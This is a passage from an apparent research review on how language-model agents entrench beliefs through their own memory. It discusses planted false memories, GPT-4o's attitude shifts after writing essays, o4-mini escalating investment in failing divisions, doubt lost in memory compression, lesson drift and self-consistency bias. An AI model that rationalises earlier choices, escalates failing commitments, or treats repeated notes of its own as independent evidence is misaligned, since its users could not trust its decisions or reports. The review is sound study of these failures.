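| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 47% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 27% |

Wang and Koch call the surviving commitments "remarkably durable". That seems too strong, since seven of the eight models dropped most planted answers after a single counterargument. Still, it is odd that so many survived, because the model only had to return to the position it had originally preferred. Calling an answer the model's own made it easier to plant, but how a model came to adopt an answer had no detectable effect on whether the answer survived.

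Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how often a false memory would both take hold and survive one objection: about 86 per cent for Qwen-2.5, 23 per cent for GPT-4o, 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.4. Wang and Koch link the decline to training against sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the newer models are also more capable in other ways. Nobody appears to have published the same test on later models.

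Planted memories may also be the wrong test, because the researchers always chose a position that the model had not preferred. A newer model therefore had reason to doubt that it had ever held that view. An agent's real notes mostly record choices that the same model was inclined to make anyway, so it has much less reason to question them. GPT-5.4 could resist planted memories and still rely too heavily on its own notes.

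The experiment doesn't show why GPT-4o gave more weight to its own supposed answer. The model may have treated its own judgement as more reliable than another AI's, or it may have followed the human pattern of keeping to a moral position once taken. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the previous answer was its own but had been decided by a coin toss. The answer would then be worthless as evidence, so if the model still followed it, trust in its own judgement could not be the reason.

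### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known and most disputed experiment on justification in a language model. The experiment adapted the induced-compliance essay procedure for GPT-4o. In October 2024, the researchers had the model write 50 essays in favour of the Russian president Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution in statistics, each in a new conversation with ChatGPT's memory feature turned off.

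After each essay, the researchers told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on what it had just written. GPT-4o then rated Putin on four seven-point scales covering his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his handling of the economy and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence the next. GPT-4o rated Putin about one standard deviation higher after praising him, and about one lower after criticising him, than it did after the statistics essay.

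In this first experiment the prompt told GPT-4o that it could choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the second, with 900 conversations, half the prompts offered that choice and the other half simply ordered an essay. The effect of an essay is again the difference from the statistics essay, in standard deviations of all the ratings:

| Essay | Effect under orders | Effect under apparent choice |
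|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Apparent choice made the effect about a third larger in both directions. About three quarters of this larger effect was present without any choice, and Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from what they call a context window effect, in which a positive essay makes the model's later words more positive. They argue that this cannot explain the rest, because a positive essay should raise the rating by the same amount whether GPT-4o chose to write it or was told to.

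Choice might have had an effect only because GPT-4o wrote better or more enthusiastic essays when it had a choice. To check this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o has some functional counterpart to the human sense of self, but denied that it is conscious or experiences dissonance as people do.

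This argument holds for the essay, but when GPT-4o rated Putin, its context also included the order to write the essay or the offer of a choice. Either could have changed how the model used the essay. As Bem's theory suggests, GPT-4o could have treated a chosen essay as better evidence of its writer's opinion than an ordered one, and given the rating that such a writer would give. The experiment can therefore distinguish echoing the essay from responding to choice, but it can't show whether GPT-4o was playing a character or justifying its choice.

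An experimenter could use Bem's method with outside observers by showing GPT-4o the same conversations, attributed to another assistant, and asking it to guess that assistant's opinion. If the guesses showed the same gap between chosen and ordered essays, inference about a character would be enough to explain the result.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first GPT-4o experiment, comparing essays the model had written with essays the user supplied. They made this comparison through the chat interface, through a direct connection to the model, and with the whole exchange in a single block of text. In all three versions, the ratings followed the tone of the essay, even when the user had supplied all of it. The model therefore doesn't need to write the essay for its ratings to shift, which favours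 continuation, or simple persuasion by the essay's arguments, as the explanation.

Cummins and colleagues did not retest the effect of choice. They pointed out more generally that everything a model does depends on its context, and that small changes in wording often have large effects that nobody would attribute to a self. This is a fair warning about an experiment with only one wording for each condition. But arbitrary sensitivity to wording would be as likely to shrink the effect of an essay as to enlarge it, and here the offer of choice enlarged both effects by similar amounts. Repeating the experiment with many wordings of the order and the offer would show whether the pattern depends on these particular words.

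In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues restated their claim as having two parts, the shift after writing and the larger shift after a choice. They objected that they had described mimicry and explicitly denied sentience, and they presented new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. The two sides also disagree about the term "cognitive dissonance", which Lehr and colleagues used in the published title in place of the preprint's "cognitive consistency". Dissonance implies a conflict inside the model that neither the ratings nor the essays can reveal.

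A model could have learned the effect from novels, memoirs and news reports, where people often take a side and then defend it, or from textbooks, which have described the dissonance experiments for decades. It therefore seems doubtful that nothing in the literature predicts the effect, as Steven Lehr argued in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) on the grounds that dissonance, unlike prejudice about groups, is not known to be embedded in language. In 2024, 39 laboratories tested people and found no reliable effect of choice, so GPT-4o's behavior matched the textbook account of people more closely than the behavior of those people did.

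Lehr and colleagues also stress that their effects are far larger than those in studies of people. This comparison means little because the effects are measured in standard deviations, and repeated runs of one model can vary much less than people do. Even a modest change in the ratings can therefore look enormous.

### Investing in failing divisions

Barkett and colleagues gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, a choice with more at stake than repeating an opinion. They ran 6,500 trials in four experiments based on Staw's investment task.

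The first experiment, with 2,000 trials, kept Staw's four groups and his sums of money. These are the average amounts, in millions of dollars, that o4-mini gave from the second sum of 20 million to the division that had received the first investment:

| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

Staw's participants who had made the first choice gave the failing division about 13 million. o4-mini instead moved most of the money to whichever division was doing better. If it were trying to justify its earlier choice, it should have given more to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had inherited, but it gave slightly less. However, when o4-mini was responsible for the first choice, it also read that senior management was watching and that its job depended on good judgement, which may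 have made it more cautious.

In the second experiment, also with 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch. It supported reinvestment after bad results in none of 500 trials. The summary figure of 26 per cent "escalation support" is misleading, because it averages support for all the vice president's plans, including plans to switch. After good results, o4-mini supported leaving the successful division in 85.8 per cent of trials and staying with it in only 5.6 per cent. It is hard to see what measure would give these results for a sensible adviser, so the experiment adds little beyond the finding that o4-mini did not support reinvestment after bad results.

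In the third experiment, two copies of o4-mini discussed the new investment over three rounds of messages, always after bad results. When one copy was the vice president and the other an assistant who could only advise, Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 115 of 249 trials, or 46.2 per cent. When the copies decided together as peers, they counted it in 249 of 251, or 99.2 per cent. These are percentages of trials, not of the money that went to the failing division.

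The difference between the escalation rates, 46.2 per cent in unequal pairs and 99.2 per cent in equal ones, is striking, but the paper does not state how large an allocation had to be to count as escalation. Its table also gives the same figures, 0.462 and 0.992, as the average share of money for Consumer Products. Those averages would give about 0.73 overall, but the table has 0.487. The paper reports average amounts instead of rates for the solo trials, so we cannot use them to measure how much the discussion itself added.

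In other experiments, Wang and Koch had copies of a model argue about the moral dilemmas in groups of four, and found that one supporter facing opposition sometimes strengthened a commitment more than unanimous support did. GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer rose by 13 points when all three others supported it and by 27 points when one supported it and two opposed it. When all three opposed it, GPT-4o's confidence fell by 15 points and GPT-5.4's fell by 38.

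The fourth experiment produced the most often quoted figure. In 2,000 trials, o4-mini played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was now failing while its rival improved. The vice president had stock options that depended on the failing division, and also faced a damaged reputation, an insecure job, a divorce and a child's university fees. On average, the model gave the failing division 68.95 per cent of a 50 million dollar budget, and it gave at least 60 per cent in 97.45 per cent of trials.

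The natural explanation is that o4-mini was playing the character it was given. The researchers wrote the twenty years of loyalty into the prompt, so o4-mini had made no earlier choice of its own to justify. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to support the division. Barkett and colleagues applied all the pressures together and compared the result only with an even split. They ran no version without the pressures, so it is unclear whether the long loyalty, the stock options or something else made the difference.

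The model also seems to have repeated a few calculations many times, which would make its 2,000 trials much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate decisions. The lower quartile and the median of its answers were both 64.61 per cent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60 per cent. So roughly a quarter of the trials or more must have given exactly 64.61 per cent, and another quarter or so exactly 83.60 per cent.

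None of the four experiments gave the model lasting memory. It read about its past in the prompt or earlier in the same exchange. The budget was also fixed, so the model couldn't raise the total at stake. A test of whether an agent's own memory locks it into escalating commitments would need several rounds and a budget the agent can increase. The test could also combine the first and fourth experiments by giving o4-mini the vice president's biography in every trial and varying only whether that vice president or a predecessor had chosen the failing division. If only the biography mattered, the character it describes would explain the escalation. If the model also spent more on its own choice than on an inherited one, that would be evidence that it escalates to justify its earlier decisions.

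### Programming the psychological theories

Researchers can also make a model follow a theory by writing the theory into its instructions. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, used Gemma 2, an older Google model, to build simulated people that answered a series of questions before acting. In the Festinger version, they listed their attitudes, beliefs and recent behaviour, looked for contradictions and chose a way to remove any that mattered. In the Aronson version, they looked only for threats to their view of themselves as moral and competent. In the Bem version, they answered what kind of person they were, what situation they were in and what such a person would do there. A fourth version had no theory, only the basic instructions for playing a character.

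In a version of the boring-task experiment, a simulated participant called Priya agreed, for 5 dollars, to tell the next person that the task was fun. The Festinger procedure detected that she found the task dull and the payment too small. It generated three ways to resolve the conflict and selected the thought that 5 dollars was reasonable for a quick favour. The program then stored this thought in Priya's memory, where it could influence what she did next.

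The versions based on each of the three theories reproduced the classic result, rating the task higher when paid 5 dollars than when paid 200. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average ratings for 5 and 200 dollars were 0.92 and 0.09 for the Festinger version, 0.77 and 0.39 for Aronson, and 0.94 and −0.02 for Bem. Without a theory, they were 1.15 and 1.33. In another experiment, participants expected to eat a dead worm, waited ten minutes and then learned they could measure it instead. Between 60 and 86 per cent of the characters with a theory ate it anyway, compared with 80 per cent of people in the original study. The characters without a theory always measured it.

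These results do not show that Gemma 2 rationalises by nature. The Festinger procedure included a prompt explaining that people usually rationalise completed actions instead of reversing them, so the model was following a description of the effect. Matyas and colleagues also adjusted the simulations repeatedly until they matched the human results. Early simulated participants treated the boring task as meditation, or helped the experimenter out of kindness, which left them with nothing to rationalise. The researchers then added memories stating that the participant found the task tedious and considered 5 dollars a very small sum.

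Matyas and colleagues present the simulations as evidence that each mechanism is *sufficient* to produce the human pattern, given the right surroundings. Since three different mechanisms produced it, the match doesn't show which of them operates in people, let alone in a model that wasn't programmed with any of them. The version without a theory failed, but this shows only that Gemma 2 did not produce these effects while playing these characters. It doesn't contradict what Lehr and colleagues found in GPT-4o under quite different conditions.

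For a long-running agent, the simulations matter more as a warning about its software. A developer might add a routine step, similar to the Festinger procedure, that finds contradictions between an agent's past actions and its present beliefs, resolves them and saves the result. If the step's instructions favour explaining past actions over reversing them, the agent could develop a habit of justifying itself that its underlying model did not have.

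## How can notes harden a guess into a fixed belief?

A claim in an agent's memory can start to look more certain without new evidence. Each time the agent shortens, generalises or reuses the claim, it may drop a detail that would have given a later reader reason to doubt it. Researchers have tested most of these steps, but usually one at a time.

The table follows a claim about supplier A in a made-up example. An order arrives three days late, and A's sales representative thinks a port strike was probably to blame, but nobody checks whether it was.

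| Step | What the agent stores or does | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Writing it down | "Order 14 late. A's rep thinks probably the port strike, unconfirmed." | Other explanations, such as a shortage at A's warehouse |
| Shortening | "Order 14 was late because of the port strike." | The doubt, and who supplied the explanation |
| Generalising | "A is dependable. Its delays come from outside events." | The fact that the rule rests on one case |
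| Retrieving | Reads the rule when order 19 is late too | The difference between the two cases, since there is no strike this time |
| Acting | Reorders from A without asking B for a quote | The chance to see how B would have done |
| Recording again | "Order 19 delayed by outside events. A still dependable." | The fact that the new note only repeats the old one |

The store now contains two notes that blame outside events, and nothing in either shows that both depend on one sales representative's guess.

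### How the doubt disappears

An agent loses some information as soon as it settles on one explanation. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out. The agent stores "API X failed", which leaves out the possibility that the service was only busy.

An agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, put a lower limit on the errors this causes. If answering a later question takes H bits of information from the history, the summary keeps only B bits, and there are K possible answers, then

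error rate ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ K

Suppose the question has 1,024 equally likely answers, so H is 10 bits, and the summary keeps 4 bits. Any model that relies only on the summary will be wrong at least half the time. A more capable model can't recover what the summary left out, but an agent that kept the original log could go back to it.

Expressions of doubt are especially easy to lose because they look like padding. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. Both rewrote every hedged remark in the test as a flat statement. A simpler store kept the original wording of every remark.

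Kwon then gave five models the same false statement in different wordings and had them decide on requests that depended on it. All five acted on the statement when it was presented as fact, and naming a source made much difference to only one. When the statement included "probably", two models stopped acting on it and the other three did so half as often or less. "Reportedly" did little to stop most models from acting on it. In a related test, an agent that approved spending had a note giving an outdated budget that was too high. When the note stated the figure as fact, the agent decided about two thirds of the requests wrongly. That rate depends on the mix of requests Kwon constructed, so the comparison between wordings is more useful. These models did discount a doubtful claim when the text still expressed the doubt.

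In a second paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon tried to preserve the doubt. He wrote each of 60 claims twice, once with the doubt in a bracketed aside and once with it in a labelled certainty field. Two Claude models then compressed each claim along with seven others into a total of 25 or 12 words. Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 14.4 per cent of the asides and 30.3 per cent of the labelled fields, and Sonnet 4.5 in 40.8 and 56.1 per cent. Making the asides longer did not help.

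Losing a claim entirely is less harmful than storing it as bare fact, because a missing claim can't mislead anyone. At the 25-word limit, Haiku dropped 52 per cent of the claims with asides and stored 28 per cent as bare fact. With labels, it stored only 11 per cent as bare fact. These limits were severe, and under looser ones the strongest model in an earlier round kept the doubt every time. Memory software may still do worse than ordinary summarising at preserving doubt. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports that in 10 to 13 per cent of cases, summarisers lost all information about whether anyone had verified a claim, and that all five memory compressors in its test lost it far more often.

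### What rewriting does to a lesson

Generalising removes the cases behind a claim and can also produce claims that no case supports. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes how agents combine individually plausible facts into a memory that the evidence does not support. Such a memory can be harder to reject when the evidence is scattered through the history. But a checker who saw only the citations would have rejected many sound memories, because nearly 60 per cent of the memories whose citations did not support them had support elsewhere in the history.

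Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied what happens when an agent keeps revising its lessons. Their main test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract coloured-grid problems. Each puzzle shows grids before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change. The researchers built every puzzle by combining one of six rules for picking objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or moving them. They therefore knew which puzzles were of the same kind and could tell when a lesson had mixed up different kinds.

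One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. GPT-5.4 was given the correct solutions one at a time, updated its lessons after each, and went through the set ten times. When it tried the same puzzles again with these lessons, it solved only about 54 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the share it *failed*, but the results in the body show that it failed about 46 per cent.

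The fall from 100 per cent exaggerates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 happened to solve. A larger test gives a fairer estimate. It repeated the whole process ten times on 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 after one round of updates and 38.5 after ten, so the lessons lowered accuracy by about 20 points. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 failed 40 per cent of the puzzles in all ten runs. Bad luck can't explain this, because a model that solves a puzzle half the time would fail it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand.

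Zhang and colleagues blame the rewriting because the agent had only correct solutions to learn from, and because the same solutions gave better results when it processed them differently. In ten repeats with the original 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0 per cent accuracy when it drew its lessons from all the solutions at once and 55.8 per cent when it updated them one solution at a time. Long contexts were not the cause either, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) lowered accuracy by less than four points.

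The researchers limited what GPT-5.4 could see or do at each update to find out which part of the updating did the harm. The table shows its accuracy on new puzzles of the same six kinds after 400 updates. Without memory, it solved 38.6 per cent of them.

| What the agent could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
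| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles instead of lessons | 76.6% |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, letting the agent rewrite lessons lowered its score by 20.8 points, and showing it earlier lessons lowered it by 20.0. These effects are too close to rank, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging step. The effect of seeing earlier lessons matters more for lock-in, because it means that an old lesson can distort a new one even when the agent never edits either. This harm seems to build up over many small updates, since hiding the earlier lessons did not help when the agent processed eight puzzles at a time. The last gap in the table, between 70.0 and 76.6, may have little to do with generalising, because the 76.6 per cent came from solutions stored as program code, while solutions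 described in ordinary language scored 70.4.

A remembered lesson can make a model fail a puzzle it could otherwise solve. After ten rounds with the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 had merged everything into a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. A new puzzle only required erasing all objects of one colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the lesson, it treated the coloured object as a frame, erased the objects it should have kept and failed all ten.

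In another run, GPT-5.4 saw its failed attempts as well as its successes. Two of its five final lessons described a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, but no puzzle used that rule. The researchers traced it to a line of code that kept recurring in the failed programs, a bug that GPT-5.4 had recorded as a pattern in the puzzles.

On a web page also called *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Dylan Zhang suggests why this happens. The model generates each update as new text based partly on the previous one, so specific and surprising details tend to drop out, and the memory drifts towards the kind of lesson the model would write by default. One lesson first mentioned "max size", the property that solved the puzzle, but after 50 rewrites it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute". The experiments support the claim that repeated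 updating loses useful detail, but they don't measure what the model would write by default, so the direction of the drift is still a conjecture.

Agents that kept raw records usually did at least as well as agents that wrote lessons. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time without memory, 91.1 per cent with records of past attempts, and between 57.1 and 75.3 per cent with three published methods for writing lessons. Lessons sometimes did better. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74 per cent with one kind of lesson and at most 70 per cent with raw records. Agents that could choose what to store kept mostly raw records, and agents that could keep or delete records but not write lessons did at least as well as them.

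Stronger models had the same problem. Four of them ran in a coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its memory. By step 400, GPT-5.5 had fallen from 78 per cent without memory to 68 per cent with it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had fallen from 28 to 18. GLM 5.2 finished at its no-memory score of 22, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 48. All four had scored higher at earlier steps, although the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one.

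### Following the closest match

Raw records helped in these experiments partly because they contained correct solutions, but a working agent also stores its mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this with three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent retrieved the past tasks most similar to the new one and used them as examples.

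Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's answer resembled the old answer, a pattern they call "experience-following". This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the driving agent retrieved the same past tasks, but with correct answers in place of its own. Its performance improved at once, so errors in the old answers had been making the new ones worse. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap between its performance with its own stored answers and with the correct ones widened over time. The researchers would expect this if the agent was copying its mistakes into new records and then copying those.

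The hospital and driving agents did worse when they stored every answer they gave than when they kept a fixed set of examples. The hospital agent answered 16.9 per cent of questions correctly with a fixed set of 100 examples and 13.0 per cent when it stored every answer. The driving agent scored 40.5 and 32.5 per cent, and the network agent hardly changed. Agents that stored only answers close enough to the known correct ones did better than with either of the other methods, scoring 38.9 per cent on the hospital questions and 50.9 per cent on driving. Experience-following can therefore spread good answers as well as bad ones.

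A false note can also override knowledge the model already has. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. On a new arithmetic problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent recognised that the answer was 61, then doubled it and answered 122. This is a single illustrative case, but *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a causal test in a simulated world where agents build towers. One agent's memory file contained the false belief that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the experimenters erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

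Models tend to give too little weight to new evidence that should correct such beliefs. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when they learn of an exception to the rule behind it. The models showed a significant bias towards the existing conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One model, Qwen3-32B, lost nearly all of this bias when it reasoned at length before answering. An agent that reasons at length might therefore judge a complaint about supplier A fairly, but it still can't weigh a quote from supplier B that it never asked for.

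### When one source counts twice

After an agent acts on a note, it writes another, which can look like independent support for the first. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports this effect in four memory designs. The effect appeared when agents repeatedly wrote retrieved claims back into memory, but not when they only read them. The experimenters planted the original claims, so the results don't show how often this happens in normal use.

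Copies of the same evidence can make an agent overconfident. Suppose an agent starts with even odds on whether A is dependable, and one piece of evidence favours A by two to one. The agent should then be 67 per cent confident. If it finds four copies of that evidence and treats them as independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to one, and its confidence rises to 94 per cent. This reasoning would be sound if the notes came from four sources, and the agent may have no way to discover that they don't.

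A false claim can also persist without multiplying. *KEEPER* studies agents that keep a single running summary and rewrite it after every action, using the previous summary and the latest observation. It defines self-consistency bias to cover only false claims already in the summary before an update, not new errors. The paper also doesn't treat agreement between successive summaries as proof of accuracy, since a summary can agree with the previous one just by copying it.

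The evidence for the bias comes from comparing one agent's summaries with what it had observed. In one summary, the agent wrote that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. It then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next summary corrected the room but not the pot. The false claim about the pot remained through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and disappeared without a correction. The mistake about the room came back later. The researchers picked this episode after the fact, so it shows that the bias occurs but not how common it is.

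*KEEPER* also compares four additions to an agent's training, which might improve its summaries for different reasons. All the agents learned by imitating demonstrations. The additions trained the model's internal state, as it wrote a summary, to do one of the following:

- predict a reward label for the latest action, which was positive if the action completed a subtask and negative if it was invalid
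- predict the next observation and summary
- match the meaning of a reference summary
- change no more than the previous summary had changed.

For the last of these, the researchers deleted, replaced or inserted something in the previous summary. They then divided the change in the internal state by the change in the summary, and penalised the model when this ratio exceeded 1. If the ratio stayed at 0.8, the influence of a false claim would shrink to about 11 per cent after ten updates. At 1.1, its influence would grow to 2.6 times its original size. But the method doesn't distinguish false claims from true ones, so it could make the agent forget both.

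These results are for a small Llama model on tasks it had not seen in training. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Addition to training | ScienceWorld score | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 92.5% |
| Predict the reward label | 49.0 | 95.5% |
| Predict what comes next | 44.5 | 91.8% |
| Match a reference summary | 40.9 | 90.3% |
| Limit the effect of changes | 48.6 | 94.8% |
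| All four | 47.7 | 91.8% |

Predicting the reward label worked best, including after a further stage of reinforcement learning, when the ScienceWorld score reached 50.5, compared with 42.1 without any addition. The gain on household tasks was only four out of 134. More importantly, nobody checked whether any of this training reduced self-consistency bias. The same parameters wrote the summaries and chose the actions, so an agent could have scored higher by acting better on summaries that were just as wrong.

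### Beliefs that move with the text

Text in a model's context can change its opinions even when the text isn't a record of the model's own choices. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them a task that added text to their context, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, to see whether behaviour changed.

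GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions and 40.6 per cent of its choices after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 24.9 and 40.0 per cent. The safety questions were ones on which the two models disagreed, so the rates may be lower for other topics. Reading long political texts had less effect than debate. After reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its stated positions on political questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent.

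The test closest to an agent with a memory had models do their own research and collect notes. Their stated positions moved by 10.8 per cent for Grok 4 and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5, less than after long reading. Geng and colleagues think the shift was smaller because research agents save short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. But the models' choices changed about as often as after long reading, at 24.7 per cent for Grok 4 and 9.9 per cent for GPT-5. Asking an agent for its opinions could therefore miss much of how its notes affect what it does.

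The influence did not seem to depend on a few key facts. In a smaller test, the researchers hid the 200 sentences most relevant to each political question, and Grok 4 still changed its position on 90 per cent of the questions after reading conservative texts. They measured its positions immediately, so they do not know how long the changes last.

A model that changes its mind this easily can still hold a fixed belief if its memory stays the same. If the harness supplies the same unqualified statement every morning, a model that follows its context will reach the same conclusion every morning. It might drop that conclusion just as easily if the text changed, but the agent writes most of the text itself.

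### A toy model of the tipping point

A small calculation shows how this feedback could produce lock-in. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose that an agent reviews a plan every week and either continues it or pauses. Let p be the probability that it continues, and let n be the number of stored notes for the plan minus the number against it. The log-odds of continuing, ln(p / (1 − p)), are

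−1 + 0.5n

With no notes, the agent continues the plan with probability 0.27. Each extra note for the plan raises the log-odds of continuing by 0.5. After every review the agent writes one note, for the plan if it continued and against it if it paused. The notes therefore record its decisions and contain no information about whether the plan is working.

If the agent keeps every note, n rises by 1 with probability p and falls by 1 with probability 1 − p. The average change is

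p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is zero when p is 0.5. The log-odds are then also zero, so −1 + 0.5n = 0, which gives n = 2. Below this tipping point, the agent tends to pause, which adds notes against the plan and makes pausing still more likely. Above it, the agent tends to continue and records more reasons to continue.

Now suppose that half the notes of doubt get lost. A pause then lowers n by only 0.5 on average, and the average change becomes

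p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

This is zero when p is one third. The log-odds are then ln(0.5), or about −0.69, so −1 + 0.5n = −0.69 and n is about 0.6. Support for the plan can now grow even while the agent is twice as likely to pause as to continue.

The difference matters most for an agent that starts with a single note in favour. If it keeps every note, its chance of settling into continuing for good is just under 25 per cent. If it loses half its notes of doubt, the chance is about 61 per cent. The effect is worse if consolidation turns half the notes of doubt into notes of support. The notes from pauses then cancel out on average, so n tends to rise from any starting point and there is no tipping point.

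The model also shows why evidence can come too late. Suppose a report of serious losses lowers that week's log-odds by 2. When n is 3, the report cuts the probability of continuing from 0.62 to 0.18, and the agent will probably pause. When n is 10, the same report cuts it only from 0.98 to 0.88.

Real models probably respond less steeply to repetition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that the log-odds of a behaviour grow less than in proportion to the number of examples in the context. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same idea to calculate when a model will tip from scepticism to commitment. If the log-odds are b + γN^(1 − α), where N is the amount of evidence in the context, the tipping point is

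N = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

With b = −1, γ = 0.5 and α = 0, this gives 2, as in the toy model. If α is 0.5, each further note counts for less, and the result is 4. Notes would still harden the agent's belief, but it would take more of them.

The toy model produces lock-in but, like the basic memory loop, it doesn't raise the stakes. When n is 100, an agent that buys from supplier A will almost certainly buy from it again next week, but the order will be the same size as the first.

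## Does changed behaviour survive when the notes are corrected?

Correcting an agent's notes usually changes what it does next, though often by less than the person correcting them hoped. The old behaviour can persist because of a conclusion the agent had already drawn from the note, an earlier request from its user, or the state of the world. Researchers have found little evidence that it persists for other reasons.

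### Where a leftover could sit

Hysteresis is the part of a change in behaviour that remains after its original cause has gone. Physicists use the word for iron that stays partly magnetic after the field that magnetised it disappears. Let C be a behaviour's score before a change, E its score while the change is in force, and R its score after someone has reversed the change. The share left over is

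h = (R − C) / (E − C)

A value of 0 means that the behaviour returned completely, and a value of 1 means that it did not return at all.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) tests a numerical mood that carries over from one turn to the next, and measures the area between the mood's path down and its path back up. A language model on its own should always give an area of 0, apart from random variation, because it keeps nothing between calls. In the paper, the area was zero by construction without carried-over state, 4.36 with simple carry-over, and 21.19 when the mood had the most momentum.

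Losing stored text can have the same effect. In *CrystalMem* (2026), researchers cut agents' memories to a quarter of their size and then restored the space. Agents using four existing methods recovered only 71 to 89 per cent of their earlier capability, because the deleted entries did not return. Agents using the researchers' own method recovered 98 per cent.

When an agent's old behaviour outlasts a correction, the cause must be some remaining text, some missing text or some fact about the world. If the owner of the online shop deletes the diary entry praising supplier A and the agent orders from A again, it may still have a general rule that it derived from the entry, or a standing order may still be open. The agent may also think that A is the better supplier, in which case the entry was never the cause.

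### Restoring an edited self-description

A 2026 experiment tried to measure h directly in GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent's original self-description contained instructions to be careful, ask clarifying questions and be open about what it did not know. The experimenter replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive adviser who kept caveats to a minimum. After the agent had built up memories from a series of messages, the experimenter restored the original description but left the memories in place.

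The test had five workplace problems, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a large customer's system. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 for how strongly they showed the decisive style with few caveats.

| Self-description | Memories | Score for the edited trait |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Present | 7.0 |
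| Original, restored | Present | 5.4 |

The share left over was

h = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring the description therefore undid only about a third of the change. The other two thirds seem to have come from five user messages stored in the agent's memories, not from its period under the edited description, which would be more worrying. In those messages, the user said that the team hated long analysis, rewarded people who moved quickly and wanted a next step instead of a list of possibilities. One message asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness.

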